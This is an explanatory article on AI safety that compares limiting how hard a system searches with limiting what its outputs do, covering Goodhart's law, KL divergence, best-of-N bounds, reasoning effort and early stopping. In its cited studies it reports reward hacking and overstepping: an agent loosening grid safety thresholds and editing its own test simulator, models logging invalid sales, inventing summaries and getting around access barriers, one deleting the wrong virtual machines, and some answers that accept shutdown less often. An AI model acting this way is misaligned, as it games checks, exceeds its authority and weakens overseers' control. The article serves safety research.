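# Limiting how hard an AI system searches versus limiting what its outputs do

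## What it means to limit the search and what it means to limit the outcome

Some AI systems decide what to do by searching. They generate possible actions or plans, score each one, and carry out one that scores well. The score rarely captures everything the designers want, and a strong search tends to find plans that score well but that the designers don't want. Designers can limit the search, so that the system examines fewer options, stops sooner, or settles for a good option instead of the best one. They can also limit the outcome, by penalizing side effects or by blocking outputs that a separate check flags as harmful.

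A common illustration is a system with the task of painting one car pink. In the wiki entry *Mild optimization*, a mild system paints the car and stops. A less mild system keeps going because it can always raise the probability that at least one car is pink. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and painting every car within reach raises the chance a little more. In the companion entry *Low impact*, a low-impact system paints the car with the smallest possible footprint, so it avoids, for example, self-replicating paint machinery that keeps spreading after the job is finished. It can still search as hard as possible for the plan with the smallest footprint.

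Each restriction might cover a gap in the other. A system that searches at full strength for the plan with the smallest impact will also find any subtle flaw in how its designers measured impact. A system that searches only mildly might still find an easy plan that fills the galaxy with pink cars. *Mild optimization* therefore calls for both restrictions, although researchers disagree about which contributes more.

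### Policies, scores and what the designers want

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It gives a probability to each action in each situation, and in current systems it is usually a trained neural network. The proxy score is the measurable quantity that the designers set the system to raise. It stands in for the true value, which is what the designers actually want but nobody knows how to write down in full. The base distribution is how likely each option is before any selection for score. For a language model, this could be how often each answer appears when someone samples many answers to the same question.

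*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy score rewards few outages and code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then edits the simulator so that the code keeps passing. The score is now excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system achieves a high proxy score in a way that fails the designers' purpose.

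An agent that took random actions on the same codebase would do very little damage, since it would struggle to get even one change accepted. Marklund and colleagues emphasize this. The danger in their example comes from the agent's skill at raising the wrong number, which is the basic reason for limiting search.

### Sorting the methods

A process limit restricts how strongly a system selects among its options. An outcome limit restricts what the chosen output is or does, whatever search produced it. Only an outcome limit requires a person or program to examine the output or its consequences in order to apply it.

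| Method | How it works | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search budget | Caps the number of candidates, or how many steps ahead the system looks | Process |
| Early stopping | Ends training on the proxy score before the score stops rising | Process |
| Satisficing | Accepts any option whose expected score passes a threshold | Process |
| Sampling temperature | Sets how much randomness enters the choice | Process |
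| Quantilizing | Picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, ranked by proxy score | Process |
| Impact penalty | Subtracts from the score in proportion to how much an action changes the world | Outcome |
| Output filter | Blocks outputs that a separate check judges harmful | Outcome |

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made nearly the same distinction by listing impact measures and mild optimization as separate open problems. They put early stopping, satisficing (which can still accept an extreme plan if it passes the threshold) and quantilizing under mild optimization. They also gave the example of chess programs and other computer games, whose makers often reduce the computer player's search depth so that a human has a chance of winning.

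Taylor and colleagues also warned that many systems are mild optimizers only because they lack resources and ability, and that this mildness disappears as the systems improve. They regarded any safety method as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not finding a particular strategy. A cap on the number of candidates may fail this demanding standard, for instance if a trained network searches further inside its own computation, where the cap does not apply.

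### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. In AI safety, Goodhart's law means that optimizing hard for a proxy score eventually stops improving the true value and may lower it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. Some of the examples below come from that paper and some from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

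- Regressional: a high score is partly merit and partly error, so picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will find them worse at basketball than their height suggested.
- Extremal: hard selection leads to situations unlike the ones in which the score and the goal went together. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
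- Causal: the score and the goal were correlated, but raising the score does not bring about the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals manipulates the score. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras.

Any inexact score brings some regressional error. The causal, extremal and adversarial variants matter more for choosing a limit, because Demski and Garrabrant expect them to appear roughly in that order as the search gets stronger. In the extremal case, a weak search may give no sign that the score is about to fail. A designer who sees good behavior in a low-strength test has therefore learned little about how the same system will behave at high strength.

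Hard selection does not always do harm, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy score as the goal's true value plus an error, and model a stronger search as a higher bar that the proxy score must clear. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, raising the bar keeps raising the average true value of the surviving options, even though the correlation between score and goal among them shrinks toward zero. For example, if the error is independent of the goal and has half its variance, then at high bars each extra point of proxy score adds roughly two thirds of a point of true value.

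The opposite happens when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. An extremely high score is then much more likely to reflect a huge error than a huge success. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal. As the bar rises, the expected goal falls toward its minimum, and for one setting of the tail, doubling an already high bar cuts the expected goal to about a quarter of its previous value. That rate depends on the link between error and goal that they built into the example, so it does not hold in general. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar pattern across the distributions that researchers have studied, with further optimization having a worse effect the heavier the error's tail is relative to the goal's. In practice, designers can observe neither the goal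 nor the error directly, so they seldom know which case they are in.

### Optimization pressure and KL divergence

Optimization pressure is how far selection moves the choice away from what would have come up without it. The usual gauge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities P after selection with the base probabilities Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

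Suppose the base distribution contains four ways of painting the car, each with probability 1/4. With no selection, P equals Q and the divergence is zero. If the system discards the two lowest-scoring ways and tosses a coin between the other two, each of those has probability 1/2. That is twice its base probability, so the divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the system always takes the top-scoring way, that way has four times its base probability and the divergence is 2 bits (1.39 in papers that use natural logarithms). Always choosing an option with a base probability of 1 in 1,024 would give a divergence of 10 bits.

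This sum does not depend on what the options do. The divergence is 2 bits whether the top-scoring way of getting a pink car is to spray-paint a car carefully or to steal a neighbor's pink car and swap the plates. For the same reason, requiring a policy to stay within some KL divergence of a policy that people already trust is a process limit. Although it constrains the distribution of outputs, it does not depend on their effects, and any safety it offers comes from the trusted policy.

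Marklund and colleagues use the same quantity to build an adjustable search. Their agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence from a base distribution over policies. They call λ the optimization pressure. When λ is close to zero, the agent behaves like the base distribution, and as λ grows, it moves further from that distribution to raise its expected proxy score. Their base distribution covers the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing yet about the environment or the true value. They prove that, however little the designers manage to convey about what they want, some proxy score and some positive λ do better on average than this uninformed starting point, as long as there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Under the paper's conditions, however, fully maximizing the proxy score ends in catastrophe unless the score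 carries a prohibitive amount of information about the true value.

The theorem about moderate pressure shows that a good setting exists but gives no way to find it. The basic form of the theorem about full maximization assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of similar outcomes, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of outcomes but not at all between them. Real preferences are surely more regular than that, so the theorem is better read as a reason for concern than as an estimate of how much information a safe score would need.

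The rise and fall also appears in experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy models to imitate it. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then declined. During the rise, quadrupling the divergence therefore only about doubled the improvement. The 2022 paper also cautioned against extrapolating its curves, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but a more capable system might be able to.

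### What counts as a guarantee

In this field, a safety guarantee is a bound that follows from stated assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the proxy score and the true value share a scale and differ by at most ε for every policy the system could choose. Then a system that picks the policy with the highest proxy score falls short of the best achievable true value by at most 2ε. This is because the truly best policy has a proxy score at most ε below its true value, the chosen policy has a proxy score at least as high, and the chosen policy's true value is at most ε below its proxy score. If the error is at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.06.

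This guarantee needs no limit on the search, but its assumption must hold for every available policy, including strange ones that only a strong search would reach. Small errors on tested cases do not establish that it holds for the rest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced the quantilizer, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. It is hard to imagine anyone vouching for the score of every possible trading plan. A quantilizer requires only that plans drawn from a trusted distribution have small expected harm, but its bound is weaker and loosens as the selection gets stricter.

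A bound means little unless we know what it assumes. It also matters what the bound covers, how much performance the method gives up, and what would make the bound fail. Taylor and colleagues had a strict guarantee in mind, such as a system making "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, because a single mistake could be catastrophic in some settings.

An imaginary case lets us compare the methods with numbers. Demski and Garrabrant offer a simple version with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, while optimizing as hard as possible may mean choosing only from the bad ones. In our version, a source, perhaps a trained model, proposes plans for some task, and one plan in a million does harm that the proxy score doesn't count. That plan could rank anywhere, with no better chance of coming first than any other. It could also rank at the very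 top if the harmful step is what makes it so effective, as it was when the grid agent loosened the safety thresholds.

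## Search budgets and sampling temperature

The most direct way to limit a search is to cap how many options it compares. Best-of-N sets that cap at N. A source such as a language model proposes N candidates, a scorer gives each a proxy score, and the system outputs the highest-scoring candidate. At N = 1 there is no selection, and the output is an ordinary draw from the base distribution.

### What best-of-N guarantees

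Best-of-N can only output something that the source has proposed. Take an option that the source proposes with probability p on each draw. If the draws are independent, the option is missing from all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the system outputs it is therefore at most

$$1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np$$

This argument doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds even if someone built the scorer to favor harmful options. It also applies to a set of options if p is their combined probability. If the source rarely proposes harmful options, best-of-N multiplies that small risk by at most N.

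The KL divergence takes a little more work. Rank the options by score and let u be an option's percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 before selection. The best of N candidates falls below percentile u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density is N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density. The average of log u is −1/N here, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

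The formula is exact when ties and repeated candidates never occur, and an upper limit when they do.

We can apply both results to the imaginary source from the previous section, where one plan in a million does harm that the proxy score doesn't count.

| N | Bound on harm (Np) | Chance of harm if the harmful plan scores highest | Chance of harm if its rank is random | KL divergence at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
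| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.5 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 (no information) | 63% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 18.5 bits |

If one in a million sampled plans is harmful, the bound reaches 100% at a million candidates and no longer limits the risk. The true worst case is about 63%, because a million random draws miss every harmful plan about 37% of the time. If the score is unrelated to harm, the risk stays at one in a million however many candidates are drawn. A search budget protects against a scorer that prefers harmful plans, and designers usually don't know whether theirs does.

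The budget also has to cover the system's whole period of use. A system that handles a thousand tasks with N = 1,000 per task draws a million candidates in total. If the harmful plan always scores highest, the chance that the system carries it out at least once is again 63%.

The KL bound is a much weaker guarantee than the factor of N. Best-of-1,000 stays within 8.5 bits of the source, but so does a policy that chooses the harmful plan 48% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the source. Best-of-1,000 can't do that, because it can't make any option more than a thousand times likelier. Two methods with the same divergence can therefore differ greatly in the worst harm they allow.

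### Why the true value rises and then falls

Selecting the highest-scoring of N candidates mostly removes poor ones when N is small. When N is large, the selected candidate almost always comes from the very top of the ranking, with an average percentile of N/(N + 1). Its true value then depends on what the top-scoring options are like.

Suppose that options at percentile u of the proxy score have an average true value of u − u^100. This rises with the score until about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the very top, as it might if the highest scores went mostly to options that exploit a flaw in the scorer. The expected true value under best-of-N is N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100), which is 0.49 for one candidate, 0.82 for ten, 0.49 again for a hundred and 0.09 for a thousand. Over the same range, the average percentile of the chosen option climbs from the 50th to the 99.9th, so someone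 who watches only the proxy score sees steady improvement.

The 2022 scaling study by Gao and colleagues made this rise and fall in the gold reward familiar. It also suggests that a small search budget gives up little improvement, because the gold reward initially grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Going from 10 candidates to about 740 quadruples the KL divergence, so it would only double the improvement, even ignoring the decline.

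*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this pattern. "Inference time" is when a trained model produces its output, rather than when it is learning. The definition applies to any selection method with an adjustable strength, such as N, where more strength raises both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if there is a threshold past which the expected true reward is lower than it was at the threshold. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

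The paper's main theorem is an attempt to identify when hacking is inevitable. It applies to best-of-N and similar methods. For any bounded true reward, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Under this theorem, hacking occurs when the true reward increases with the proxy score at the bottom of the ranking and decreases with it at the top. If the true reward increases at both ends, its expected value rises steadily with stronger selection.

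This claim is too strong as stated. Adding one term to the example above shows why. Let the true value at percentile u be u − u^100 + u^10,000, which stays between 0 and 1 and increases at both ends. Under the claim, the expected true value should rise steadily with N, but it is 0.82 at N = 10, 0.18 at N = 1,000 and 0.91 at N = 100,000. The proof seems to fail because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The claim of a single turning point does hold if the true value changes direction only once as the score rises, which is probably the usual case.

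A weaker claim holds without any assumption about how many times the curve changes direction. As N grows, the expected true value approaches that of the highest-scoring options. If that value is lower than the expected true value at some moderate N, the curve must fall at some point after that N.

### Tuning the budget

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune looks for the N at which the true value peaks. The designers collect a sample of outputs and obtain both a proxy score and a true score for each one. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the point where a slightly larger N would no longer help. With r(u) for the true value at percentile u, that means solving

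$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

For the first example above, the solution is N = 10.

One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, generated by Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. The proxy score equaled the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the relationship was reversed. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a tuned, softer form of selection achieved about 10% more expected true reward than plain best-of-N once there were around 50 or more candidates.

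They then tried proxies with errors nobody had designed. They trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model, and in some runs they added noise to a quarter of the labels. They used these reward models to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning avoided the decline in cases where hacking appeared, but the best setting was no selection when the proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout.

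HedgeTune is difficult to apply because it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger model as judge, or with a reward model too expensive for everyday use. That seems reasonable for ordinary quality but does much less for rare harm, since a sample of 12,600 plans has little more than a 1% chance of including the one-in-a-million plan. A designer could therefore find the N with the best average without learning how harmful the worst plans are.

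### Fixing the scorer instead

Some researchers would rather fix the reward model than limit the search. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that a reward model is roughly accurate on typical responses, and that a large N does harm because it turns up atypical ones. Their method, called caution, subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each response's score.

The method measures unfamiliarity by training a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal activations at one layer. This network trains only on ordinary responses from the language model, so its error is small on similar responses and large on strange ones. The size of that error is the penalty. The system still draws N candidates but picks the one with the highest score after the penalty.

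The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on problems with known answers. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, MATH-500 harder math, and BigBench-Hard difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Unfamiliarity penalty alone | Both together |
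|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K the repair nearly removes the need for a small budget. In one example, a long, wrong answer that the reward model had ranked first out of 1,000 dropped to 996th, while a short, correct one rose from 976th to first. However, larger predictors caught fewer bad answers even though they matched the activations more closely, apparently because they also predicted well on unfamiliar text. Predicting the features of a random network, a standard technique for measuring novelty, worked much less well.

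The results on BigBench-Hard are less encouraging, since the combined score falls 7.5 points from its peak and ignoring the reward model altogether works best. Yu and colleagues could see this because they had the correct answers, and a designer without those answers wouldn't know which column of the table to trust.

Caution also leaves the worst-case bound unchanged. The factor of N holds for every scorer, so a better scorer can lower the actual rate of harm without improving the guarantee. The penalty applies to unusual plans, but a harmful plan can look ordinary. For instance, the grid agent's loosened safety thresholds might be a one-line change of a kind that programmers make every day.

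Some methods do provide guarantees against reward hacking at large N. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier method that keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the base policy and stops performance from falling as N grows. They consider it too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses, including the better ones. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) introduces another variant that provably eliminates reward hacking, with the caveat that it may also be too conservative in practice.

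### Two meanings of temperature

Designers can also weaken a search by adding randomness, usually through a setting called temperature. This term can refer to two different procedures, only one of which has a bound like the one for best-of-N.

Boltzmann selection applies randomness to whole options. It multiplies each option's base probability Q(x) by a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score s(x), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

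$$P(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{\beta s(y)}}$$

The temperature is 1/β. At β = 0 (infinite temperature), the score has no influence on the choice, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the top-scoring options. Marklund and colleagues' adjustable agent follows the same formula, with λ in place of β and whole policies as the options.

Suppose every score lies between s_min and s_max. The numerator is at most Q(x) times exp(β s_max). The denominator is an average of weights that are each at least exp(β s_min), so it can't be smaller than that. Dividing one by the other gives

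$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\le e^{\beta(s_{\max}-s_{\min})}$$

This exponential caps how much likelier any plan can become, as N does in best-of-N. If scores run from 0 to 1, the cap at β = 6.9 is about 1,000, so the risk from the one-in-a-million plan is at most 1 in 1,000. At β = 13.8 the cap is about a million, so the bound on that risk is about 1 and no longer offers any useful protection.

This bound depends on the scale of the scores, whereas best-of-N uses only their ranking. Multiplying all the scores by ten while leaving β at 6.9 raises the factor from 10^3 to 10^30. If the scores have no upper limit, there is no bound.

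Exact Boltzmann selection isn't practical for a language model, because the denominator adds up every text the model could write. Soft best-of-N is a workable substitute. It draws N candidates and then picks one at random, with weights exp(βs), instead of always taking the best. The limits from N and from β then apply together. With Δ for the score range, no option can become likelier by more than a factor of

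$$\frac{N e^{\beta\Delta}}{e^{\beta\Delta}+N-1}$$

which is never larger than N or exp(βΔ). With 1,000 candidates, scores between 0 and 1 and β = 2, the factor is about 7.3. The price is that weak candidates win more often. Soft selection was also only a modest help in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (2026), a robot experiment that combined best-of-N with a safety check.

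Best-of-Poisson, Khalaf and colleagues' alternative to soft best-of-N, has one setting to tune instead of two. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many candidates. When the proxy scores are percentiles, the result is almost indistinguishable from exact Boltzmann selection, and the two KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 at equal expected score. The harm bound also holds, with the average number of candidates, μ + 1, in place of N.

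The temperature setting in most language model products changes how strongly the model favors likely tokens. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. Near zero, the model almost always writes the most likely token, and above 1, unlikely tokens become more likely.

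Temperature sampling uses no proxy score, and either raising or lowering the temperature T can make harm much more likely. Suppose a harmful plan consists of 20 successive choices, and the model gives the harmful option a probability of 50.1% each time. At T = 1, the full plan comes up about once in a million runs, since 0.501^20 is roughly a millionth. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable option, so the plan comes up every time. If the harm instead lies in a single token with a probability of one in a million, next to one ordinary alternative, raising T from 1 to 2 increases that probability to about one in a thousand, because it replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling.

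Small changes at each token compound over a long output, so a modest temperature can still cause a large change in what the system does. Token probabilities also don't indicate consequences, since the commands for reading a file and deleting it may differ by one token. So we can infer little about how hard a model was searching from a developer's report that it ran at low or high temperature.

### Reasoning effort as a search budget

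In most current models, the amount of reasoning is a more important search setting than N. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, in which they can try strategies, find mistakes and start again. Developers let users adjust how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, calls this setting reasoning effort and defines it as the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem.

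Lowering reasoning effort is a process limit because it leaves less room to compare options. But the best-of-N guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each step of reasoning builds on the ones before it. A plan that would almost never come up in one quick attempt may be the normal result of twenty minutes of deduction. The formula also requires a value for N, and nobody can count the candidates considered during reasoning.

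These settings may not even limit what they appear to limit. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told the open model Qwen3-14B how many tokens it had for reasoning and varied that number 32-fold, from 512 to 16,384. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the median length of its reasoning rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. The model stayed within the 512-token limit in 1.9% of cases.

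A hard cutoff does limit how many tokens a model generates, but it also lowers accuracy. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the same model got 60.0% right when the researchers stopped it after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Effort levels that a developer trains into a model seem to reduce accuracy less. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, low effort seems to work mainly by making the model finish sooner. Completed answers at low or medium effort were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than high-effort answers cut off at the same length. Carlon and colleagues did not measure misbehavior.

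For agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, a cap on each step may have no effect. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 thinking tokens per request and found the resulting sessions indistinguishable. The median turn used 420 tokens under the larger budget and 387 under the smaller one. The model's thinking totaled roughly 18,000 tokens for a first program, but it was spread over many short turns, so a single request rarely came near the cap.

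A cap on the number of steps is the more natural budget for an agent. If each step does harm with probability at most p, whatever happened before it, then T steps do harm with probability at most Tp. This is hard to guarantee because p must hold after any earlier events, including failures. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each run starts just after the agent meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model from July 2026, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs. A rate of harm measured on ordinary steps would badly underestimate the risk of the step after a failure.

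### Misbehavior at low and high effort

If reasoning effort behaved like N, misbehavior should increase with it whenever the task has an exploitable flaw. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests this most directly, using eight purpose-built tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, one of the files to summarize is empty, and the automatic check accepts any invented summary in the right format.

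They ran six models, mostly from 2025, at low and high effort. For three of the six, the budgets were 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. All six exploited the flaws more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three models. Every model also had at least one task where more effort led to less exploitation. For example, more effort made the Claude models less likely to log invalid sales, but made OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to do so. The two Claude models did worst, or tied for worst, with no written reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that less search means less hacking.

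Other changes had larger effects. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that this training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. Telling models that they could skip an impossible task, which doesn't change their reasoning budget, brought the rate of invented summaries below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%.

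OpenAI reported a similar pattern in simulations of internal coding work, where GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, although the rates stayed low. In one case, a user had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others instead. OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest effort settings, which are common in internal use. This is plausible, but the comparison is between two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

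Models differ in how longer reasoning changes what they say about being shut down. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) asked models how they would feel about being unplugged in favor of a better assistant, along with similar questions. As reasoning got longer, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and barely changed for DeepSeek R1. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. The answers are statements rather than actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference it was describing was real.

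*RT-Safe* (2026) tests models on navigation tasks that continue in real time while the model thinks. It reports that raising effort from the default to a higher setting increased collisions across eight models from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode, while task success barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.8%. But slow responses explain at least part of the increase. Several of the models made more progress per decision at higher effort, so the extra collisions aren't good evidence that harder search found more harmful plans.

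The largest effect, by contrast, is that models respond more safely when they reason more. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests in which the pieces of a harmful request are scattered through a long text. Models responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. At low effort they typically put the pieces together but failed to recognize the result as harmful, so a tight budget removed the reasoning that would have led them to refuse.

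So limiting reasoning effort doesn't reliably improve safety the way limiting N does. Increasing N optimizes harder for the same score, while increasing effort gives a model more opportunity to pursue whatever it was trained to pursue, which can include following the rules. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fit this explanation. At the same maximum effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around barriers in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In extremely difficult hacking exercises with a tempting shortcut planted in the test equipment, Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI warns against reading too much into the zero, partly because Astra also shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested.

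## Stopping training early

Developers can also limit optimization during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The longer this continues, the further the model's behavior moves from where it started.

The hard part of stopping early is knowing when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from a geometric picture of training, and proves that this rule prevents the true value from falling if designers can say how wrong the proxy score might be.

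### Policies as points, rewards as directions

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in space. A reward function gives a number to every action in every situation, and a policy's expected score is the sum of its frequencies weighted by those numbers. The reward function therefore defines the direction in which moving the point raises the score fastest. Moving the point at right angles to that direction leaves the score unchanged.

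The points that correspond to possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The faces are there because a policy can't take an action with a frequency below zero. The corners are policies with no randomness. With two situations and two actions in each, the polytope is a flat polygon.

Suppose the proxy reward points straight up the page, and the true reward points 30° to the right of it. Training starts in the middle of the polygon and moves the policy straight up. Each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy score and 0.87 (cos 30°) to the true value. Then the policy reaches the polygon's upper edge, which rises toward the left at 20°. It can't go straight up anymore, so training moves it along the edge, up and to the left. Each unit now adds 0.34 (sin 20°) to the proxy score but lowers the true value by 0.17, because moving left reduces the true value more than moving up increases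 it. Someone watching the proxy score would see slower progress but no decline.

A steeper edge would have been harmless. At 45°, each unit of movement along it would add 0.71 to the proxy score and 0.26 to the true value. The true value rises along edges steeper than 30°, the angle between the two rewards, and falls along flatter ones. Because the polygon is convex, its edges get flatter as training climbs, so the true value becomes more likely to fall the longer training goes on.

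### The stopping rule

A flat edge shows up in the proxy score as a small gain for a given amount of movement. Designers can therefore spot a dangerous turn without measuring the true value, provided they know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The rule is to stop at the first policy for which the next step would give

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert$$

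Here J is the expected proxy score, π_i is the policy after i steps and η_i is its point in the polytope. ‖R‖ is the size of the proxy reward, counting only directions in which a policy can move. In the sketch, the size is 1 and sin 30° is 0.5. The rule allows the climb through the interior, which gains 1 per unit, and stops at the edge, where the gain would drop to 0.34. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem has it right.)

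The proof considers every true reward within θ of the proxy. While the gain per unit stays above the threshold, the next step can't lower the value under any of these rewards, but once it falls below the threshold, the step lowers the value under at least one of them. If training always takes the steepest available route, the gain per unit never recovers, so every later step carries the same risk. The rule therefore finds the last point that training can reach without risking a drop in true value. The proof depends only on how often the policy takes each action, not on how it computes them.

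Karwowski and colleagues also call this point optimal in the worst case, meaning that no other point on the path has a higher true value under the least favorable candidate. In the sketch, this holds when value is measured as the gain over the starting policy. The true reward might lean right, in which case sliding left loses value.

In higher dimensions the claim is slightly too strong, because the candidate that falls at the next step may not be the least favorable one overall. Suppose there are three equally common one-step situations with two actions each, and the proxy favors the better action by 3, 2 and 1 points. Let θ be 17.5°, and let the policy start by choosing each action with equal probability. The rule stops training when the policy always makes the first two choices correctly and makes the third correctly 75% of the time. Training until the third choice was also always correct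 would raise the worst-case gain by about 1.6%. The rule still guarantees against a fall, but it can stop training earlier than the worst case requires.

Setting θ too low can void the guarantee. If the designers in the sketch believed the angle was at most 15°, their threshold would be 0.26. The gain of 0.34 along the edge would exceed it, so training would continue, and the true value would fall the whole way. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the result is as bad as with no stopping rule. Setting θ too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary.

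A safe value of θ may allow very little training. Suppose a proxy gives no weight to some harm, and the true reward is the same except for a penalty on that harm ten times the size of the whole proxy reward. The angle between them is then roughly 84°, and the threshold is 99.5% of the largest possible gain, so training would have to stop at almost the first face it reached. For severe harms that the proxy omits, the theorem protects mainly by ruling out most of the optimization.

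### What the rule cost in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 squares a side, a walk along a cliff where the agent can slip, branching trees, and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 situations. In each world they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. They then varied how hard the agent optimized each proxy.

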